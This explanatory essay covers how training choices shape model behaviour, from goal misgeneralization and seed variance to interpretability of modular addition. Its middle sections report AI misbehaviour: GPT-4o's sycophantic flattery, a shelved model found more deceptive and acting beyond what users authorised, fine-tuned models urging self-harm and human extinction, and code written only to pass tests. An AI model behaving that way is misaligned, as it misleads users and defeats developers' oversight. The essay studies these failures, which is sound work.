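The designers intended the agent to reach the coin and avoid obstacles. Running right was a by-product. It earned full reward on every training level, so the data could not distinguish it from coin-seeking, just as the four rows of XOR cannot distinguish counting from measuring distance.

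Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was instead heading for the wall by letting it pass through. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

In another game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training task had never required a choice between colour and shape, so it's hard to say that either result was the intended one.

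More varied data largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. A maze with a piece of cheese in the top right corner needed more variation, because the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

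### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

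Suppose, for example, that the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 4 and 7. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 6.2. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 6.5 to 6. The individual scores are the same in both cases, and a developer could have a good reason for including each signal.

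The sycophantic model failed while doing well on the reward it was trained on, which Langosco and colleagues call reward misspecification. Their CoinRun agent, by contrast, scored poorly on its original reward once the coin had moved. Training in more varied situations would help the CoinRun agent, but more thumbs-up data of the same kind could make the sycophantic model's flattery worse.

The results of OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. The company released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had designed the default personality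 to be useful and supportive, and that such qualities can have unintended side effects.

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a model's urge to flatter with a squirrel's instinct to hoard nuts, which works even though the squirrel doesn't understand winter. They argue that models are in practice learning to win a thumbs-up rather than to do people good. OpenAI's account supports their claim that this signal pushes models toward flattery. But it also suggests that another signal had been limiting the flattery, so developers had more control over the outcome than the comparison with natural selection implies.

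In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* added that the model had become better at finishing tasks and that OpenAI still had to investigate the cause of the regression.

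### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a stranger by-product. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise with secure code, or with insecure code in an educational setting.

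Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Correct advice in the same fields did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously absurd advice. When they varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000, misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice but only at 75% for code.

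Reinforcement learning had the same effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it can't carry as many hints about character as a written answer can. Wang and colleagues suggest that general malice must be easy to bring out, perhaps because the model already represents it.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, and found 2.1 million of them. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On their account, a model learns many personas in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones because that lowers the loss, but those personas also affect how the model answers everything else.

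*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced features of this kind in four open models to pretraining text. The researchers searched a million web documents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If those stories are the source, people who wrote old thrillers contributed to an AI system's behaviour without anyone intending it. However, finding matching documents is weaker evidence than removing them and training again.

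Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each test question and the bad training data in the model's internal activity. Questions closer to the data tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across twelve combinations of model and data. Simply instructing a model to act as an evil character produced no such pattern. The same content also caused on average 52.5% less misalignment as code than as advice.

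A single answer is probably harder to predict than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged questions in groups of up to twenty and reported the best layer of each network. But the dependence on format is hard to explain if fine-tuning simply switches on one evil persona. The two accounts are partly compatible if fine-tuning strengthens malicious features mainly in contexts that resemble the training data.

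The size of the effect also varies greatly. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the field of the training data. Their score is

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of the first figure may reflect lost ability, since that model also did worse on ordinary tests. The second may say little about Qwen's resistance, because the fine-tuning method adds small matrices to only some parts of a network and left much of this one's unusual architecture untouched.

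Training on insecure code, the original cause, gave an average score of 0.00 across the eight models on the eight questions that most studies use. The models did become more discriminatory, but this did not show up in their answers to those questions. Each combination was trained only once, so it is unknown how much the results depend on the seed.

### Changing what the examples imply

If the same insecure code is harmless in an educational setting, developers may be able to prevent the spread by changing the context instead of the answers. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding an instruction that calls for the unwanted trait to each training example, then removing the instruction before evaluating the model.

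In one simple experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems, written in Spanish and in all capitals. Normally a model learns both habits. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" came before every training example, GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals but answered in English. The instruction also made it learn the capitals less well, which did not happen with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

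Tan and colleagues think the method works because the instruction makes the trait unsurprising. This would matter because, with cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that token. If an instruction raises the probability of a correct Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.99, the size of the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.01, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general.

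In experiments on emergent misalignment, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the broad misalignment caused by three data sets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each. One of the three contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any fault in the code did not help, so the meaning of the added words matters.

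Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had similar success in four other settings, including code written only to pass the given tests. They also found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it prevents the model from learning that behaviour, which makes it possible to choose a good instruction in advance. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) applies the idea to dangerous biology. Its method puts a special marker in front of hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data, rather than removing them all, and also trains the model to refuse the same questions when there is no marker.

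These methods can leave the behaviour in place for certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment after inoculation, though they had never used it in training. For a company whose customers write their own instructions, that is a serious weakness. Changing the training schedule looks less promising. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and was better aligned elsewhere. (Developers can also act on the gradients directly, which belongs with the methods for steering weights.)

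### How often post-training hits its target

Cases like these attract attention because post-training, the stage after pretraining, usually does roughly what developers want. The control groups in the same experiments are good evidence of this. Domingues and colleagues paired twelve of their thirteen data sets with a version that had the same questions but good answers, and models trained on the good answers showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. Rewarding models for admitting ignorance also changed the rates of false answers and abstentions in the intended directions.

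Post-training can also repair damage quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on 120 examples of secure code. Misalignment fell to 0.1%, because of a single ambiguous answer. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, although health was unrelated to the original fault. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original levels even after longer training.

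Developers can also deliberately train a model to behave unsafely. OpenAI made a "helpful-only" GPT-4o for internal use by removing refusals from its training data and rewarding it for answering every request. The model answered harmful requests, as intended, but it also suggested suicide to vulnerable users who had not raised the subject. Nobody at OpenAI knew about this until Wang and colleagues came across it.

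In that case, and in most of the failures above, training achieved its target but also had a side effect. Post-training fairly reliably produces behaviour that developers include in the data and measure. Most of the evidence for its reliability comes from those measurements, so there is less reason to trust it for behaviour that nobody thought to test.

### Signs of a by-product

A developer who notices an odd behaviour can first check whether anyone asked for it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a behaviour that nobody had asked for. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. The word was most common when users had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses did.

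The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language and did not mention goblins. To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the data sets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher. OpenAI intended the model to be playful, but the goblins were a by-product of how the reward measured playfulness.

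The behaviour also spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. Mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions as with them, and some of the model's own answers then became training examples for later models. Such spread is a warning sign when a developer wanted the behaviour to stay in its original setting, but it doesn't by itself show that the behaviour is a by-product. A developer who teaches politeness with medical questions will be glad to see it in answers to legal ones.

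The developer can also check by separating what she wants from whatever usually accompanies it, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. To test for sycophancy, she could ask a model the same factual question twice, once as a user who believes the right answer and once as a user who believes a wrong one. If the model's answer changes with the user's belief, it depends at least partly on agreeing with the user. She also needs to know how well a model would do if it ignored her aim, which the randomly moving program showed for CoinRun.

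Some by-products show up inside the network before they affect its answers. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the feature for morally dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who checked only the answers would have missed this change, but to catch it she would have needed to know which of 2.1 million features to watch.

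Counting how often a word appears is not always enough to tell whether a model overuses it. When OpenAI searched its training data for other overused creatures, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but had to look at what the answers were about to learn that most of those mentions were legitimate.

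## Finding out which choice fixed a property

OpenAI traced the goblins to a single reward by comparing scores. A developer who has no such cause in mind can instead define the property, decide how to measure it, and retrain the network several times, varying only one choice. If the property remains, that choice didn't fix it, at least over the range she tried.

In practice it is hard to vary only one thing:

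| Choice | A change to try | What tends to change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Draw new starting weights | The order of the examples, if the code draws both from one seed |
| Data | Remove one kind of example | The amount of text, and so the number of training steps |
| Loss | Alter one number in a reward | The size of the gradients |
| Optimiser | Replace Adam with SGD | The step size that works best |
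| Architecture | Remove weight sharing | The number of weights, so the starting weights can't stay the same |

It makes sense to vary the seed first. If networks that differ only in their seed score up to five points apart on a test, a two-point gap between one run with the old loss and one with the new could come from the seed alone. The developer therefore needs several runs of the original recipe and several of each variant.

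### How many runs, and what they cost

For a property measured by a score, by a standard rule in statistics, a developer needs about 16 × s²/d² runs of each version, where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real difference. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, 1,000 times each on a standard language task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. To detect a difference of one point, a developer would need about 10 runs of each version with the smaller model and about 80 with the larger.

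Using a longer test can take less compute than training more models. Most of the spread in the smaller model's scores came from the particular questions in the test, and the estimated standard deviation with unlimited questions was only 0.21 points. Picking good seeds therefore helped very little, since the 15% of smaller models that scored best on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 points on another.

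A property that is either present or absent in a trained network may appear in all of ten runs and still be far from universal. If training produces it 74% of the time, it has about a one in twenty chance of appearing in all ten.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A model with 410 million weights trained on 300 billion tokens of text therefore needs about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, or some 1,600 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Renting the processor for that long costs a few thousand dollars. Ten runs of the original recipe and ten with each of the other four choices changed make fifty runs. A single training run of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024 with 405 billion weights, took about a thousand times as much computation as all fifty together.

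### One hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known test of how much the random seed matters, McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

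The seed made little difference on three measures from the standard test. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average, and all 100 got the same 526 questions wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to detect shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. It usually works on ordinary examples but fails on the pairs below, where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Random guessing would score 50%.

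| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

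Developers of such a system would intend every copy to tell who visited whom, but under their training recipe the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. In the last row, by contrast, every copy failed on passive sentences, so the cause must be something they shared. Varying the seed can't show whether that was the pretrained weights, the fine-tuning examples, the architecture or something else.

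### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). This is a problem when those networks behave differently on other kinds of data.

D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic model with two adjustable numbers. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how many people each patient infects per day and D is how many days a patient stays infectious. The rate is 0.3 if β is 0.5 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.35 and D is 20. The two epidemics can't be told apart from early case counts, but at the peak, 23% of the population is infectious at once in the first and 58% in the second. When the researchers fitted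 such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

For neural networks, researchers retrain with different seeds, confirm that the resulting networks score about the same on the ordinary test, and then give them a stress test. They check whether the stress-test scores vary widely, whether the ordinary scores fail to predict that variation, and whether it reflects systematic differences between the networks rather than luck on a few questions.

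Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image network, differing only in their random seed, averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs but only 0.3 on brightened ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. The seed therefore matters much more for some kinds of robustness than for others, and nobody could have known which kinds without testing the copies on altered photographs.

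They also trained five BERT models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each of them 20 times. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at working out what a pronoun refers to, but some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and the pretraining seed accounted for part of this variation.

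A fault that recurs with every seed needs a different explanation. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink did predict the diagnosis in the training data, so retraining would probably produce another network that relies on ink. The developer has to change the data to remove that fault. If a fault varies with the seed, she can keep a run that lacks it, provided she has a test that detects it.

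### Language models from ten seeds

These studies mostly vary the seed in fine-tuning. For pretraining, the fullest public evidence comes from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*. They trained five small language models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, from ten seeds each on about 300 billion tokens. The seed set both the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

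Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly very similar across seeds, but the individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between answers with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers, and found a value of about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

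Two of the fifty runs, both of models with 410 million weights, had sudden jumps in the loss and ended with lower accuracy than the other eight runs of that size. Someone who had trained only one model, and happened to use one of those two seeds, might have blamed the architecture or the data.

### What different networks have in common

The weights look completely different from one seed to the next, partly because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. If we swap the two hidden units in the counting XOR network and average the result with the original, position by position, we get −ReLU(a + b − 0.5). This outputs −0.5 when one input is on and −1.5 when both are, instead of 1 and 0.

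The remedy is to match the units before comparing the networks. Han and colleagues describe a method called Git Re-Basin (2023), which reorders the hidden units of one trained network to line up with those of another and can then merge the two by averaging their weights. Where this works, the different seeds led to much the same solution, with the hidden units in a different order.

Matching hidden units fails when the networks' mechanisms differ. The XOR network that measures distance has two hidden units, as the counting network does, but however one pairs them, the averaged network outputs 0.75 instead of 0 when both inputs are on. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a similar finding that, among McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERTs, the copies that used grammar and the copies that relied on shared words lie in separate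 basins, regions of low loss with higher loss in between.

Networks with different architectures have no units to match one to one, so researchers compare their representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each input. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these representations are converging. As image models and language models get larger, they increasingly agree on which things are similar. Huh and colleagues proposed that the networks are all approaching one statistical model of reality, an idea they named after Plato's theory of ideal forms. If they are right, much of what a large network learns comes from the world its data describe, and the engineer's choices other than the data matter less.

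Their main measure uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, it takes the ten other pictures that the image model represents most similarly and the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to the picture's own caption, then counts how many of those captions belong to those pictures. Chance would give about 0.1 matches per picture. Three criticisms from 2026 concern what such scores mean.

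Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some other similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Longer lists of numbers produce more accidental similarity. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the most similar pair. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

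To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recorded the score τ that shuffled data exceeded only 5% of the time. The corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the raw score, or zero if s is below τ. If s is 0.4 and τ is 0.3, the corrected score is 0.14. The correction lowered the correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a popular measure that uses all pairwise similarities, but left it near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

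*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because the measure of neighbours is local and ignores distances while the others are global and use them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. After correction, this agreement also rose with model size, but the trend flattened when the links' lengths had to agree too.

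The strictness of that requirement matters, though. You et al. weight each shared link by exp(−|difference in log distance|/τ), where τ is now a number they choose. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. A measure this strict gives nearly everything a low score, so there is little room for a trend to appear.

The most damaging criticism is that the comparison used too few pictures. Among only 1,024, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be any other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raised the number to 15 million, and the average number of neighbours out of ten shared by an image model and a language model fell from 1.35 to 0.08. Agreement between two models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew. When they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten, agreement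 between image and language models was stable too. Both kinds of model thus place cars near other cars, but an image model may group them by pose and a language model by make. The similarity is real, although the networks share neither architecture nor loss, but it is much coarser than a single shared model of reality.

### Is it all in the data?

James Betker, then an engineer at OpenAI, made a bolder claim in a 2023 blog post, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*. He wrote that models with enough weights and training time end up much the same if they are trained on the same data, and that the data alone determine how they behave, whatever the architecture or optimiser.

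The hundred BERTs' results on the standard test support Betker's claim, but their results on the test of shortcuts contradict it. Although the models had the same data, their scores on one kind of question ranged from 0% to 66%. The ten-seed language models fit the same pattern, since their totals were stable but their individual answers varied. Betker could fairly reply that all these models are small and that he was writing about large ones trained for longer. Testing his claim would require changing the architecture of a large model while keeping its data constant, which none of these studies does.

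A weaker version of the claim seems right. The training data determine a network's behaviour on inputs that resemble them, provided the network is large enough to fit the data. On other inputs, the seed and the other choices can affect behaviour. A larger and more varied data set leaves fewer such inputs, which may be why these choices seem to make little difference to someone who trains large models and tries them on ordinary requests.

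### When retraining is unaffordable

To find out where a behavior came from, a company can train small versions of its largest model, since it won't train the full-size model fifty times. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how much grammatical and other linguistic information their models' representations contained during training, and the curves for different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. But small models can mislead. Both failed runs had 410 million weights, so training with ten seeds at each smaller size did not reveal the problem. Accuracy also fell late in training at every size except the largest.

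Saved checkpoints, copies of the weights from partway through a run, are another substitute. They can show when a property appeared. For example, the ten-seed models began to favour male words strongly between steps 100 and 1,000 of 143,000, just as they were learning grammatical gender. A developer can also resume training from a checkpoint with one choice changed. Resuming from step 100,000 takes about 30% of the compute of a full run, but it can't change anything settled before that step. McCoy and colleagues' experiment has this limit, since all the copies started from the same pretrained BERT.

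The exact way to find out whether a training example mattered is to remove it and train again, which is impractical for billions of documents. Data attribution estimates the result of retraining from a single trained model. The best-known version, the influence function, comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. The influence function divides the slope of one example's loss by the curvature of the total loss.

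If the network with a single weight is trained on two examples, input 2 with answer 6 and input 1 with answer 5, the best weight is 3.4. At that weight, the slope of the second example's loss is −3.2 and the curvature of the total loss is 10. The estimated effect of removing the second example is therefore −3.2/10, or −0.32, which gives a weight of 3.08, while actually removing it gives 3. The estimated change is too small because removing the example also lowers the curvature from 10 to 8.

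Attribution is less accurate for larger networks. For 410 million weights, the curvature of the loss is a table with about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The method also assumes that training has reached a minimum and would return to a nearby one, but a new run might end in another basin. It can also badly underrate repeated material. If a hundred documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero, even though removing all hundred would delete the fact. Attribution is therefore best for listing documents that may be responsible, which a developer can then check by retraining a small model without them.

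### A complete test on a very small network

The network that learned fruit prices is small enough to test all five choices on paper. The original run had one receipt (€5 for 1 kg of apples and 2 kg of pears), prices that started at zero, squared error and gradient descent. The five changes are starting the apple price at €2, adding a receipt for 1 kg of apples at €3, replacing squared error with absolute error (with shrinking steps), replacing gradient descent with Adam, and adding a fixed charge that the network can learn.

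| Property | Original | Seed | Data | Loss | Optimiser | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the first receipt | €5 | €5 | €5 | €5 | €5 | €5 |
| Output for 1 kg of apples | €1 | €2.60 | €3 | €1 | €1.67 | €1.67 |
| Output for 1 kg of pears | €2 | €1.20 | €1 | €2 | €1.67 | €2.50 |
| Pears cost more than apples | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output for an empty basket | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0.83 |

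The first row depends on the data, even though it stays the same under every change in the table. The change to the data happened to leave the first receipt alone, but if that receipt had been for €10, the values in the row would have doubled. The choice of loss makes no difference here because the network can fit its data exactly.

Changing any of four choices alters the price of apples, so no single choice fixed it. The choices also interact, and changing one at a time from the original run would never reveal this. Once the second receipt is in the data, only one pair of prices fits both receipts, and the starting prices and the optimiser no longer affect the result.

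Only the architecture affects the price of an empty basket. The engineer specified the €0 price if she left a fixed charge out of the formula because an empty basket should cost nothing. If she left it out to keep the formula short, the €0 is a by-product. Every number in the table would be the same either way.

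## Working out the mechanism inside trained weights

Retraining the fruit-price network showed which choices each price depended on. It didn't show how the network works out a total, but with only two weights, that was already clear. A larger network can give the right answers by a method that nobody could guess from the answers alone. To find the method, researchers study the weights and the numbers that the units compute for particular inputs. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the work to reverse engineering a large compiled program, with the weights as the low-level instructions. Unlike trained weights, however, a compiled program usually has source code that somebody wrote.

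### Addition on a clock face

Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 in arithmetic modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, with one attention layer followed by 512 ReLU units, to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training and applied strong weight decay. Each number had its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes just before 6.

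The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that the network turns each number into a point on a circle and adds the angles. A point is a pair of numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle, and two school identities give the pair for the sum of two angles:

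cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On a 12-hour clock, with each hour worth 30°, the sum 10 + 3 works like this:

| | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300° | 0.5 | −0.866 |
| 3 | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 10 + 3 | 390°, the same as 30° | 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 | −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

An angle of 30° is one o'clock. The network scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. One o'clock scores 1, two o'clock scores 0.866, and seven o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

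On a clock with 113 hours, this would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbour 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, adding 1 moves a point k/113 of the way round. Nanda and colleagues' main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2.

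### Deleting everything else

It is easy to see patterns in a large table of numbers, so Nanda and colleagues tested their reading by replacing or deleting parts of the network. These are some of the results:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the outputs with a sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
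| Delete everything in the outputs except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Delete from the hidden layer's output the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so the last change left the network worse than guessing. But deleting the parts that the interpretation left out improved the network, which is strong evidence that the interpretation covered the parts that mattered.

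*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the ReLU units output but didn't explain how the units compute it.

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could also measure how much the network relied on them at each stage of training. It memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 passes. The circles then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen sums remained low. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which need larger weights, and accuracy jumped. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks never switched from memorised answers to the circles. As with the two XOR networks, weight decay favoured one mechanism over another that fitted the training data equally well.

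### Weights from a formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for the same kind of task. His network has one hidden layer, and its units square their totals instead of applying ReLU. For inputs n and m, unit k receives

cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)

where p is the modulus and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. Squaring this total produces, among other terms, twice the product of the cosines, and 2 cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y). The unit's output therefore contains a wave that depends on n + m. The output weights are cosines too, with a phase φ₃. If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ in every unit, the waves for the right answer reinforce each other. The unwanted waves have random phases left over, so they mostly cancel out when there are many units.

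When Gromov trained the network instead, both plain gradient descent and AdamW produced nearly the same weights as his formula. The phases approximately satisfied his rule, more closely with AdamW. Trained networks also needed fewer units than networks built from the formula to reach the same accuracy, because training adjusts the phases so that the unwanted waves cancel better than they do with random phases. His networks grokked without weight decay, so weight decay can't be essential to finding this kind of solution.

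Gromov specified the mechanism in the first network, but in the second it is a by-product of training. Even in the first, he drew the phases at random, subject to one rule, instead of choosing each one.

He couldn't find a formula for multiplication, although the network learned it. Later work suggested that networks multiply by a different, less readable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), that impression came from using the wrong mathematical tool. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 and 4 are the second and fourth powers, their product is the sixth power, which is 1. This matches the ordinary product, 8, which is 1 modulo 7. When the researchers reordered the numbers in this way for a transformer that multiplies modulo 113, they found that its seemingly disorderly weights used a few clear frequencies.

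### The clock and the pizza

Even for addition, small changes in the set-up may lead to a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention proportions, so the network could only average the two numbers' points. Averaging doesn't produce the products that the identities above need.

These networks seemed to use the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. On the 12-hour clock:

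| Sum | Direction of the midpoint from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | None | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | None | 0 |

The directions 15° and 195° are opposite ends of one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, at half the answer's angle, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. It must ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on, which ReLU units can do by computing an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza algorithm, after the slices around the lines, and named the method of adding angles the Clock.

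The Pizza fails when two numbers lie opposite each other, as in the last two rows. Using several circles helps, because a pair that is opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network only its main circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while a network with ordinary attention got 100% with three circles.

They then varied how far the attention proportions could depend on the input. Networks used the Pizza when this dependence was tightly limited and the Clock when it was less limited, with a sharp transition between the two. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher level of dependence. An engineer who widened a layer to improve accuracy might therefore change the method of addition without knowing it.

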